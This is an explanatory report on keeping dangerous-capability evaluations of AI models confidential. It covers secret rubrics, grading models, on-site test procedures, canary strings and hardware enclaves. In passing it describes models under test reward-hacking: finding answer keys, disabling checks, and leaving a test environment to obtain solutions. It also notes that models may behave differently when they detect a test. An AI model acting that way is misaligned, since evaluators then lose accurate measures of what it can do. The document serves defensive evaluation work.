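Experts therefore write a rubric, which in UK AISI's long-form tasks has levels from 0 to 10. An answer reaches a level only if it meets every requirement up to that level. An answer below 5 lacks something essential and would not work. The experts also give each requirement between one and four points, depending on its importance and difficulty, so that the grader can award partial credit.

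A rubric for a dangerous task lists the steps, shows which ones matter most and marks the omissions that would cause failure. It also has to cover every approach that might work, or the grader will mark down valid methods that the experts left out. Making the rubric more accurate therefore also makes it a more complete guide to carrying out the task.

Dev and colleagues published their rubrics for school essays and for a test of harmful requests, but withheld those for two biology tests because of the information hazard. One of the biology tests, BioTAQ, has 48 questions with up to 22 criteria each. UK AISI published a sample of the instructions it gives to a grading model, but redacted the two examples of graded answers.

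### A rubric for croissants

Suppose again that croissants were dangerous, and that a test asked: "A baker's croissants leaked butter in the oven and came out without layers. What went wrong, and what should the baker do next time?" An expert might write this rubric, with one point for each line:

1. The butter melted into the dough, so the layers disappeared.
2. Use butter that is cold but still bends, at about 14 °C.
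3. Chill the dough for thirty minutes after each of the three folds.
4. Let the shaped croissants rise below 26 °C.
5. Bake at 200 °C, so that the dough sets before the butter runs out.

A model answers: "The butter got too warm and soaked into the dough. Next time, start with cold butter that you can still bend, and put the dough in the fridge for half an hour after every fold. Let the croissants rise somewhere warm, around 35 °C, until they wobble."

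The answer earns the first point. It also earns the third, since half an hour is thirty minutes. It earns nothing for the rise, which is too warm, or for the oven, which it doesn't mention. The second point is a matter of judgement because the model gives no temperature for the butter. An experienced baker would probably award it, since bakers can judge butter by feel, so the score is three out of five, though a stricter grader would give two.

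Baking advice that lets the butter melt during the rise would ruin the batch, even if everything else in it were right. UK AISI's levels are designed for this problem, so an answer that lacks an essential step can't reach 5 out of 10, however good the rest of it is.

Someone who stole only the rubric could reconstruct most of the method. They would know how cold the butter should be, how many folds to make, how long to chill the dough, and what temperatures to use for rising and baking. They would also know which five points decide the result, and a recipe with forty instructions may not make that clear. They would still need the quantities of flour and butter, which are in any cookbook.

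The rubric is also incomplete. Croissants can leak butter because they have not risen for long enough, but a model that gave this correct diagnosis would get no credit. The expert can fix this only by adding the diagnosis to the rubric, which would then reveal more to anyone who stole it.

An evaluator could divide the rubric so that each grader sees only one line. Dev and colleagues tried something similar to improve accuracy, asking a language model to check one criterion at a time. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader, the average error on BioTAQ was 14% of the scale, compared with 12% when the grader had the whole rubric, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other biology test, the error was 9% with one criterion at a time and 4% with the whole rubric. Dividing the rubric may therefore make grading somewhat less accurate, and every grader would still read the whole answer being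 graded, which may contain most of the information in the rubric.

### Who holds what

An evaluator can give the rubric to approved experts or to a language model. If neither is acceptable, the people who hold the secret can withhold it and instead provide a list of less sensitive indicators to look for. The table assumes the model under test runs on the developer's computers.

| Grader | Where the rubric is | Where the outputs are | Who sees scores on single items |
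|---|---|---|---|
| Approved experts | On secure computers that the evaluator or a government controls | On those computers, and with the developer unless it deletes them | The experts and the evaluator |
| Language model run locally | On the evaluator's computer, in the grader's instructions and logs | On that computer, and with the developer unless it deletes them | The evaluator's staff and anyone who opens the logs |
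| Indicators | The secret knowledge stays with the experts, and the developer has the indicators | With the developer | The developer |

If experts or a local model grade the answers, the evaluator can choose to give the developer only a total score. A developer that grades its own outputs against indicators will see every result.

### Approved experts

Experts are the most reliable graders because they can recognise a valid method that isn't in the rubric and notice when a plausible step would fail. They make mistakes too, so UK AISI suggests having several experts grade the same answers. If they disagree, either the rubric is unclear or one of them is grading badly. UK AISI typically uses people with doctorates in the subject. For a hazardous topic there may be few of them, and fewer still if the law requires a security clearance.

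Expert grading is also slow. Dev and colleagues asked three research assistants with little training in biology to grade BioTAQ's 48 answers, which took about four hours, or five minutes per answer. UK AISI typically collects five answers to each question because a model's answers vary, so a test of 200 questions would produce 1,000 answers. At five minutes each, one person would need 83 hours to grade them all, and three people would need 250 hours in total. Answers of 2,000 words would take longer.

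Each additional expert makes the score more reliable, but is also another person who has read the rubric and many dangerous answers. The evaluator can at least keep the files on a computer without an internet connection.

### A language model on the evaluator's computer

A language model can grade thousands of answers without another person reading them. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 was more than a thousand times faster and cheaper than their research assistants. On BioTAQ, its scores differed from the experts' by 12% of the scale on average, while the assistants' differed by 19%. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the assistants was not statistically significant in the paper's most cautious analysis.

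These results don't show that a local grader would do as well. Dev and colleagues ran their graders mainly on Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, which an evaluator may not be allowed to use for a very sensitive rubric. To keep the rubric on its own computer, the evaluator needs a model with downloadable weights. The downloadable models in the study were versions of Prometheus, which was trained specifically for grading. On the test of harmful requests, Prometheus was off by 35% of the scale on average, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1. But Prometheus was built on an old, weak model, and downloadable models have improved a great deal since, so an evaluator should test a current one before ruling out local grading.

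Putting the whole rubric into one prompt was the simplest method in the study and the most accurate. Some alternatives tuned the grader on artificial answers that another model had written to match particular scores. These alternatives were usually less accurate, and with a hazardous rubric they would also require a model to write new dangerous answers.

A grading model may refuse to process dangerous text. SecureBio reports that two models taking its biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets. A grader with similar safety training might refuse to assess the answers. If the evaluator's software recorded those refusals as zeros, a dangerous model would look safe, so the software should count them separately and send the answers to an expert. An evaluator could retrain a downloadable model to stop refusing, but a model without safeguards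 would then be on the same computer as the rubric.

### Checking the grading model

One of UK AISI's tasks shows why a grading model needs checking. The model being tested must write instructions for genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide, while preventing the change from spreading to other plants through pollen. The grading model gave 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview a score of 5 or more, which means they should be feasible. Experts checked a small sample of answers from various models that the grading model had scored 5 or more, and downgraded more than 70% of them.

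The rubric required an answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The experts enforced this, but the grading model often accepted a generic description. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector matters, so part of the disagreement between the experts and the model may come from the rubric rather than the model.

An evaluator should have experts check some of the low-scoring answers as well as the passing ones, because checking only passing answers will reveal a lenient grader but not one that fails good answers.

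For its shorter questions, UK AISI typically has experts grade 50 answers in each test when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family. A grader that is accurate on a weak model's answers may not be on a stronger model's. UK AISI measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Its finished tests typically score between 0.75 and 0.90. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary signs that a grading model could match experts on rubrics for laboratory techniques, but calls for a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

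Government guidance now recommends this kind of check. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, belong to an international network for the science of AI testing, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's best-practice document came out on 24 July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It makes several recommendations about grading:

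- Evaluators should decide deliberately whether to automate, because automation favours whatever a machine can score easily over what they actually want to measure.
- They should compare the grader's scores with human judgements on a representative sample.
- They should use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model they compare.
- They can use several grading models or several rubrics and measure how well the results agree.
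- They should keep complete logs, including those of the grading model.

The Network also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of automated ones. In its simplest form, the method takes the grading model's average over all the answers and adds the experts' average minus the model's average on a sample that both graded. Suppose the grading model gives 1,000 answers an average of 60%. On a random sample of 50, its average is 62% and the experts' average is 50%. The corrected average is 60 + (50 − 62), or 48%. This is especially useful for a hazardous test because the experts need to read only 50 dangerous answers, though the estimate is less certain than if they had graded all 1,000.

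The recommendation to keep complete logs is harder to follow safely because a grading model's log can also show which parts of a dangerous answer are right. The Network mentions keeping questions and answers private to reduce contamination, but does not explain how to store hazardous ones. An evaluator could keep the full logs offline for a fixed period and give reviewers only the scores and settings.

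### Indicators in place of secret knowledge

Sometimes the experts can't share the rubric outside their organisation. They may still be able to provide indicators, which are signs that an answer touches on the sensitive subject. For croissants, the indicators might be a chilling time and a recommended temperature for the rise. The model's answer about leaking butter includes both, even though its 35 °C would ruin the batch. Indicators can therefore show that a model is discussing the sensitive part of a subject, but not that its answer is correct.

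The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, used indicators in its work with Anthropic. In April 2024, its specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get it to misbehave, in a top-secret environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they wanted to know whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing weapons. The programme later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

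NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, so it couldn't give Anthropic a full key to what counts as dangerous. Instead, it wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and prepared it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the outcome of a year of red-teaming but doesn't include NNSA's questions or how well the models answered them.

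Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Testing it on real conversations would have exposed users' data to the government, so Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them. Anthropic then refined the classifier based on NNSA's response.

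Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. In preliminary testing, it detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, found by solving 0.948d + (1 − d) = 0.962, where d is the harmful share. Out of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and only about 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

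Finding no false alarms among only 81 harmless prompts doesn't show that the false alarm rate is very low. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would still flag none of the 81 about 8% of the time. Even a low rate matters because real conversations are overwhelmingly harmless. If one in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, a million conversations would produce about 95 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones.

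Anthropic found false alarms after deployment. The classifier flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, and a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

The 96% figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The classifier should flag a very worrying question even if the model knows nothing about the subject. Finding out whether Claude's answers would help someone build a weapon still requires a person with the secret knowledge to judge whether they are correct. NNSA could do that in its secure environment and tell Anthropic only the conclusion. The indicators could help a developer choose which answers to send for that judgement,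 but would miss any dangerous answer without the listed signs.

### Three withheld tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) includes a withheld test that Dyno Therapeutics, an outside biotechnology company, graded against a rubric. Dyno supplied RNA sequences with measurements of an undisclosed property. The model had to predict the measurements for other sequences and design new sequences that would score highly. It made eight attempts, each with up to two hours of computer work. Anthropic sent the outputs to Dyno, which graded them by the rubric it had used for 57 human participants.

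Anthropic published two calculated scores, one for how well the model's predictions ranked the sequences and one for its best design. Claude Opus 5's average was above the 75th percentile of the human participants on both. Anthropic did not disclose the sequences or the property. It says training data is unlikely to have contaminated the test because the material is unpublished. Dyno can keep the key to itself under this arrangement, but both companies have the outputs and Anthropic learns the score of each attempt.

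The same card reports two further tests, which are more hazardous because the model has to design a complete process for acquiring a virus. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. It tested several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test, 0.802 and 0.872. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The card omits the tasks and grading criteria, and refers readers to earlier system cards for details of the tests. Deloitte staff also helped UK AISI design its long-form tasks and rubrics, so the grading may be similar, but Anthropic doesn't say in this card whether people or a model graded the answers.

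A score of 0.802 is so close to the threshold that a slightly stricter grader could have put it on the other side. Readers can't judge this without knowing how closely the grader agreed with experts, which Anthropic could publish without revealing anything about viruses. Such omissions are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared developers' reports with the STREAM standard and found all of them weak on examples of test material. A developer that can't publish a real example could publish a harmless task in the same format, with its rubric and a graded answer, as UK AISI partly did with its petunia example.

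## Running the test on the developer's premises

Hashed keys and secret rubrics limit who can read the answers, but access to the questions and the model's outputs depends mostly on whose computers run the test. In an on-premises run, the model's weights stay where they are, and the evaluator sends the questions and a means of grading to computers that the developer controls.

### Four places to run a test

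| Place | What the developer can read | What the evaluator can read |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's online interface | Questions and outputs | Questions, outputs and answer key, but not the weights |
| The developer's machines | Questions, outputs and any grading material that is readable there | The questions, and whatever results the developer returns |
| The evaluator's machines, with the weights handed over | Only what the evaluator reports | Everything, including the weights |
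| A supervised room | Whatever its staff see while they are present | Whatever its staff see while they are present |

The online interface is the easiest to use, and evaluators can keep the answer key on their own premises. But using it leaves a record on the developer's servers. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of prompts and replies. Bucknall and colleagues say it isn't clear whether outside evaluators get this option, and evaluators would have to take the promise on trust. The developer's misuse monitoring may also save a question about weapons for staff to read because the question looks dangerous.

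Running the test on the developer's own machines lets the two sides confine it to one disconnected system that only a few named people may use, and the outputs never have to reach the evaluator. This is attractive if the developer is willing to test a version without safeguards but not to let anyone reach it over a network. However, it does not hide the questions from the developer, and it exposes the grading material to them as well.

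If the developer hands over the model's weights instead, the weights are at risk of leaking rather than the answer key. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, launched a programme of this kind on 24 July, called AI Technology Evaluation. Developers submit models, other organisations submit datasets, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so that nobody can train on the data. It publishes the model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and the uncertainty. The programme began with results from a single model on three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos rather than dangerous capabilities. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it will protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a US category for government information that is sensitive but not secret. The road map lists security good enough for such data as an aim for the finished programme,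 so some of that protection may not be in place yet.

A developer that gives an evaluator the weights of a frontier model is handing over something that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and thieves target evaluators too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The consequences were limited, but the theft of a frontier model's weights from an evaluator's server would have been a far greater loss.

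One compromise is a supervised room at the developer's site, where the model runs on an isolated system with staff from both sides present. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use when outsiders inspect confidential material: on-site review rooms, escorts, personnel screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically. They propose these mainly to protect the developer, but the same room can protect the evaluator if the evaluator's representative can see every person and device that comes near the questions. People can still remember what they read, so the developer should send an operator who doesn't work on training models.

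Tests that use classified questions usually can't be run on the developer's premises, because the law requires approved computers and cleared staff. The model has to be taken to a secure site instead, as when the US nuclear agency tested Claude in a top-secret environment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says outside assessors may be particularly helpful in such subject areas because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.

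### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator has 300 short-answer questions about metals, with hashed answers, and wants a model to attempt each one ten times. The safest on-premises run takes place in a supervised room and has eight steps.

1. **Agree the scope and the report.** The evaluator and the developer write down which model they will test, how many attempts it gets, which scores leave the room and what happens if the system crashes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, which includes approving a draft report before the model is ready to test. The evidence is a dated protocol that both sides have signed.
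2. **Fix the model and its settings.** The developer names the exact version, says which safeguards are on, and sets the sampling, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. It also computes a hash of the weights file while the evaluator's representative watches. This leaves a settings file and a code that identifies the weights without revealing them.
3. **Deliver the package.** The evaluator encrypts the items, signs the package digitally and sends the password by a different route. The developer inspects the program that will run on its system, but not the items. It signs a receipt that includes the package's hash, so both sides can later show which package they used.
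4. **Isolate the machine.** The developer's operator disconnects it from the internet and the company network, turns off remote access and routine logging, and installs empty disks. The evaluator's representative checks this against a list, and both sign the list with the serial numbers of the disks.
5. **Run the test.** The representative enters the password. The operator tries a few harmless practice items first and then starts the real run. The program records every start, stop and error, and labels each run as practice or final.
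6. **Grade the answers.** The operator shuts the model down and passes its answers to a separate grading computer. The grader normalises and hashes them, compares the codes and adds up the matches. Its log records how many answers it hashed.
7. **Return only the agreed results.** Both sides read the results file before it leaves, and compare it with the protocol. They sign it, and each takes a copy.
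8. **Delete the items and outputs.** The operator destroys the disks in front of the representative. Both sign a record of the disks' serial numbers, the files on them, the time and everyone who had access.

The procedure needs more time than a test through an online interface. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, yet outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week leaves little time to inspect a program, prepare a room and repeat a failed run. But a developer may change its model considerably over 20 business days, in which case the score would be accurate only for a version that nobody will use.

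The hash of the weights helps with this problem if the developer later recomputes it for the model on sale. But the public version's safeguards and instructions may differ even if the weights are the same, and outsiders have to trust the developer about which file its servers use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary public identifier, which would at least let people compare two reports. Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about the software it is running, gives stronger evidence.

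The practice items matter because a special installation can make a model perform worse than usual. The International Network warns that a model may perform badly if its weights are stored at lower precision, its conversation format is configured incorrectly or its software is faulty. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores. For a hazardous test, the evaluator can make this comparison on a public benchmark before anyone decrypts a real item.

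The evaluator also needs questions for trying out different prompts. The Network's rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. If the evaluator applied this strictly to 300 items, 60 to 90 would be left for the score, and the developer's staff would see the other 210 or more during weeks of adjustments. The Network says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage. Writing a separate set of harmless questions in the same format would be better, because all 300 items could then be kept for the final run.

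### What is in the package

Every package contains the questions, a program that gives them to the model, the normalisation rule, the settings and some practice items with readable answers. The evaluator should keep the program separate from the data. A developer has good reason to refuse to run software it can't inspect next to its most valuable file, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that one proposal for outside audits requires the developer to read and approve all the auditor's code. If the test items are in a separate encrypted file, the developer can approve the program without reading the items.

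The grading material can take three forms:

| Form | What the package contains | Who could read the answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed key | One code per item and the hashing program | Anyone who guesses them | A copy allows unlimited guessing elsewhere |
| Encrypted key | A locked file of readable answers or rubrics, and a program that unlocks it | Whoever controls the machine during grading | The answers are readable in memory |
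| Sealed grader | A separate device with the key inside, which takes in answers and returns a total | The evaluator, and anyone who breaks into the device | The developer has to trust a device it can't inspect fully |

With a hashed key, nobody has to unlock anything, but it only works for short answers.

An encrypted key can contain a rubric for a grading model, so it works for longer answers. Encryption protects the file while it is being sent to the developer and while it is stored on a disk. But the program has to decrypt the key to grade the answers, and someone with full control of the computer can then copy it from memory. That person can also copy the questions under all three arrangements, since the model has to read them.

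A sealed grader has to be a physical device, because an engineer can take apart a program on the developer's machine and find the key. An evaluator could bring a locked laptop that accepts one file of 3,000 answers, displays the total score and then accepts no further input. The developer will worry that the laptop could carry away other data, and the evaluator will worry that someone could extract the key if the laptop stays. They can address both concerns by using a laptop without wireless hardware and destroying its disk on site.

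### 300 questions, ten attempts

The model answers each of the 300 questions 10 times, producing 3,000 answers. At the rate Bricman reports for slow hashing, one hash a minute on one core, grading takes 50 core-hours, which is about two days on a single core or just over three hours on sixteen. The grader can save time by hashing each different answer to a question only once. If the model gives four different answers per question on average, the grader computes 1,200 hashes, which takes 20 core-hours.

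Suppose 1,260 of the 3,000 answers match, for an average score of 42%, and the model got 183 questions right at least once, or 61%. Both results are legitimate, but the second would be higher with twenty attempts per question and lower with five. The two sides therefore have to choose in the protocol which score they will report. Otherwise, the developer could pick the less alarming one afterwards.

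Ten attempts at each of 300 questions give less information than one attempt at each of 3,000 questions would. If the model gets the same questions right on every attempt, the extra attempts add no information about how it would do on other questions, and the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. If it had the same 42% chance on every attempt at every question, the standard error would be 0.9 points. The true figure will be between the two.

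The following leaves the building:

- the agreed scores, with their standard errors
- the number of refusals and of answers that the program couldn't put into the standard form
- the model's identifier, the hash of its weights, its safeguards and its sampling settings
- the hashes of the program and the package
- the number of runs, including practice runs and crashes, with their times
- the signed checklist, the deletion record and a note of anything that went wrong.

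The questions, the outputs and the scores on single items stay behind until the two sides destroy them.

### Logs and deletion

Destroying the outputs conflicts with the International Network's advice to keep complete logs. If a score of 42% later looks suspiciously low, nobody can tell from the results file whether the model lacked the knowledge or the program mangled its answers.

A reasonable compromise is to keep one encrypted copy of the logs for a fixed time, say 90 days. The developer stores the file and the evaluator keeps the password, so neither can read it alone. They open it together if someone disputes the result, and otherwise the evaluator destroys the password on the agreed date. Destroying the password makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in forgotten backups, but doesn't affect any readable copy that someone made earlier.

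Deletion has to cover more than the file of questions. The model's software may leave prompts in temporary storage, error reports, performance logs and automatic backups, and the grading program may leave answers in the same places. That is why routine logging should be off before the run and the disks should start empty. By the end, the disks contain both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. Neither side will want the other to take them away, so shredding them on site is simplest.

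The deletion record shows who was responsible for which disks and makes a later lie easier to prove, but it can't rule out a hidden copy. The evaluator should keep its own copy of the package, because anyone who repeats the test will need the original prompts and grading rules. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication may also require a near-identical version of the model, and that such conditions are often hard to achieve.

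### Four failures and their signs

The developer might keep the questions in a log and train a later model on them, perhaps by accident. The clearest sign is that the later model does much better on the used questions than on unused ones of the same difficulty. Suppose it scores 75% on the 300 used questions and 60% on 150 matched questions that the evaluator had held back. The gap of 15 points is more than three times its standard error of about 4.7, which is hard to explain by chance. However, the held-back questions could be harder than the evaluator thought. The comparison also exposes the held-back questions to the developer, so the evaluator can use each set for this only once.

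Someone might also use the grader repeatedly to extract the key. An honest run needs at most 3,000 hashes, whereas trying 100 guesses for each question takes up to 30,000, or 500 core-hours. On the isolated machine, the evaluator could detect the extra guesses from the hash count in the grader's log. But a developer that has copied a hashed key can make its guesses on another computer, where the evaluator can't detect them. A sealed grader gives better protection as long as it accepts only one batch, since someone could also use the totals from repeated batches to work out the key.

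A developer that wants to look safe could run the test several times and report the lowest score. Using ten attempts per question limits this gain. If only the model's random choice of words changes between runs, the score typically varies by 0.9 points or less, and the lowest of ten runs would be at most about 1.4 points below the average. With one attempt per question, it could be 4.4 points below. A developer could gain much more by changing the settings between runs, such as by adding an instruction that makes the model refuse.

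Signs of undisclosed reruns include gaps in the numbering of the run log, a session that lasted much longer than the computation needed, and settings that differ from the protocol. Outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, as the International Network notes, so a slightly different score on a repeat run is not a sign of cheating. The log is weak evidence if the developer was alone with the machine, because an administrator could save a copy of the whole system before the run, restore it afterwards and start again with a clean log. The evaluator's representative has to be in the room to prevent this.

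Finally, someone might copy the outputs off the machine. Warning signs would include an account that isn't on the agreed list, a newly connected storage device or a disk missing from the inventory. The amount of data leaving the machine is less informative, because 300 short questions and 3,000 short answers would fit in a file smaller than a typical phone photo. A person could also photograph the screen, which would leave no trace in any log.

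The evaluator needs similar controls for any material it takes from the developer's site. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can generate and see its outputs, and everyone refers to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also sends the logs from most of its systems to a central monitor that looks for unauthorised access. It says these limits on access would reduce the damage if somebody broke in. The best argument for leaving the outputs at the developer's site until both sides destroy them is that the evaluator then has less to protect.

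### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that an evaluator puts in a test's files so that programs can recognise them. A developer can search its training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. The evaluator can also check a later model by giving it the first part of the code and asking for the rest. If the code has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, and the evaluator shows only the first 24, the model has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing the last eight. A model that completes the code has almost certainly trained on a text that contained it.

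That text might not have been the test, because if the code appears on a public web page, a model can learn it there without seeing any of the questions. An evaluator should therefore share the code only with those who need it for filtering, and give each recipient a different one. The evaluator can then also trace a leaked file to the recipient whose copy it was.

A model's failure to complete the canary code proves very little about whether it trained on the questions, because models don't memorise everything they train on and somebody may have copied the questions without the code. Logs are especially likely to omit the code. If it is at the top of the package's question file, but the program sends the model only one question at a time, the developer's logs will contain the questions without the code. The evaluator could add the code to every prompt, but the International Network warns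 that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test.

A canary also depends on the developer's cooperation, since a developer that wants to train on the questions can delete the code. It is an easy precaution against accidents and worth including in every package, but it does not stop a thief from reading the answer key.

### Keeping the grader out of the model's reach

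Like the people in the building, a tested model may look for the key if it has tools to open files or run programs. The International Network lists several shortcuts that models take, including searching for benchmark answers online, disabling checks that their work has failed and finding solution files in the test environment. A model that does this gets a score that reflects its ability to find the key, which may be worrying but is not what the evaluator set out to measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that OpenAI agents left a test environment in July 2026 and obtained test solutions from another company's systems.

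The model should therefore have no access to answer keys or graders. In the procedure above, the grading computer is not connected to the one running the model, and it receives the answers only after the operator has shut the model down. Hashed keys need the same separation, because a model that can run programs could test its guesses against the hashes. The package should arrive as two files, one with the questions and one with the grading material, and the operator should never copy the second onto the machine that runs the model.

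## Testing a secret model with secret questions in a hardware enclave

In an on-premises run, anyone with full control of the computer can copy the questions while the model answers them. An enclave is a protected area of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The developer loads its model's weights into the enclave, the evaluator loads its questions, and neither can read what the other put in. This would solve the mutual privacy problem with a tiny fraction of the computing power that secure multi-party computation needs, but both sides have to trust the companies that make the chips.

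Allen and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that such hardware can give. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't read the data, and integrity means that the computer ran the program it was supposed to run. An evaluator needs both. Without integrity, a developer could put the questions to a weaker model and pass off its answers as those of the model on sale.

### How the chip keeps its operator out

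An ordinary computer holds data in memory in readable form, so an administrator can copy it. A processor that supports enclaves encrypts the data first. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, including the cloud provider's. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

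If an administrator copied the enclave's memory during a test about croissants, the copy would contain random-looking bytes instead of a question about chilling dough. The same would be true of a disk found a year later. Once the enclave has stopped, any data left behind is useless because nobody has the key. This partly solves the problem of proving deletion, which also arises when a custodian holds both secrets. However, a crash also destroys any results that have not yet left the enclave.

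Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so GPUs need protection too. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer it. The H100 and the main processor encrypt the data that passes between them.

### Checking what is inside before sending anything

Encryption doesn't protect the questions if the evaluator sends them to the wrong program. A dishonest operator could claim that an ordinary computer is an enclave, or run a genuine enclave with software that forwards every question to the developer. Attestation, a signed statement of which software an enclave is running, lets the evaluator check for both before sending the questions.

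It relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The check has five steps:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control to it. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the program that gives the test. If Lⱼ is layer j, the running code is mⱼ = H(mⱼ₋₁, H(Lⱼ)), so the last code depends on every layer and on their order.
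2. The evaluator sends the enclave a random number as a challenge.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the final code, the evaluator's random number and a public encryption key that the enclave created when it started.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the final code with the one it expects.
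5. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts its questions with the enclave's public key and sends them.

The developer makes the same check before it sends the weights.

Suppose the evaluator expects the code 9d40 and has sent the random number 8315. If the operator adds a program that copies the questions, this changes one of the layers, so the report contains a different code, say 52b7, and the evaluator sends no questions. The operator could show yesterday's report from an unmodified enclave, but it would contain yesterday's random number. The operator could also forward 8315 to an unmodified enclave, return its genuine report and intercept the questions, but only that enclave can decrypt them.

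Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip had signed the report. The operating system must therefore have no keyboard, screen or remote login access, and its programs must be unable to send messages except as agreed.

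They speculate that enclaves could one day help in testing advanced models on skills such as hacking, because the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt if a model altered its weights or the test software. But in their own example, the chip measures each layer as it loads, so the system would miss any change a model made afterwards unless some part of it kept measuring.

### Rebuilding the software from source

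The evaluator still needs to know that 9d40 is the right code to expect. If the operator supplies that code, the evaluator must again trust the operator.

Reproducible builds remove this dependence. Programmers write software as readable source code, and another program converts it into the file that a computer runs. Converting the same source twice often produces slightly different files, perhaps because each includes the time of day. A reproducible build produces identical files each time, so the evaluator can read the public source code, build the file and compute the expected hash without asking anyone.

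An evaluator who lacks the skills to do this can rely on someone else who has done it. All honest builders get the same code, so one builder publishing a different result is enough to expose a substitution.

Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, which are secret software inside the processor. Users have to trust Intel or AMD for these layers, and they already rely on those companies' signatures. Trask and colleagues point out two limits on that trust. The report's signature depends on the version of this software, so a machine with an older version can't pass as having a newer one, and an evaluator can refuse any version with known faults. The manufacturer also ships the same software to every customer, so an operator can't use it to target one evaluator.

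### Two customers in one machine

An enclave protects a customer's data from the owner of the computer. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't read the test items and the evaluator can't read the model's weights, so the enclave also has to protect two customers' data from each other.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the solution with the millionaires' problem. Two people want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that reads both balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the attestation and then sends their balance. This is safe because both have read the program and could refuse to take part if it had a line that printed the balances.

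In the same way, the developer and the evaluator both have to approve all the code before the enclave runs it. The evaluator checks the developer's code for anything that could save or send the questions, and the developer checks the evaluator's code for anything that could copy the weights. Unlike the millionaires' program, this code may also be secret. The developer's code for running the model can reveal the model's design, and the evaluator may not want to disclose how it grades.

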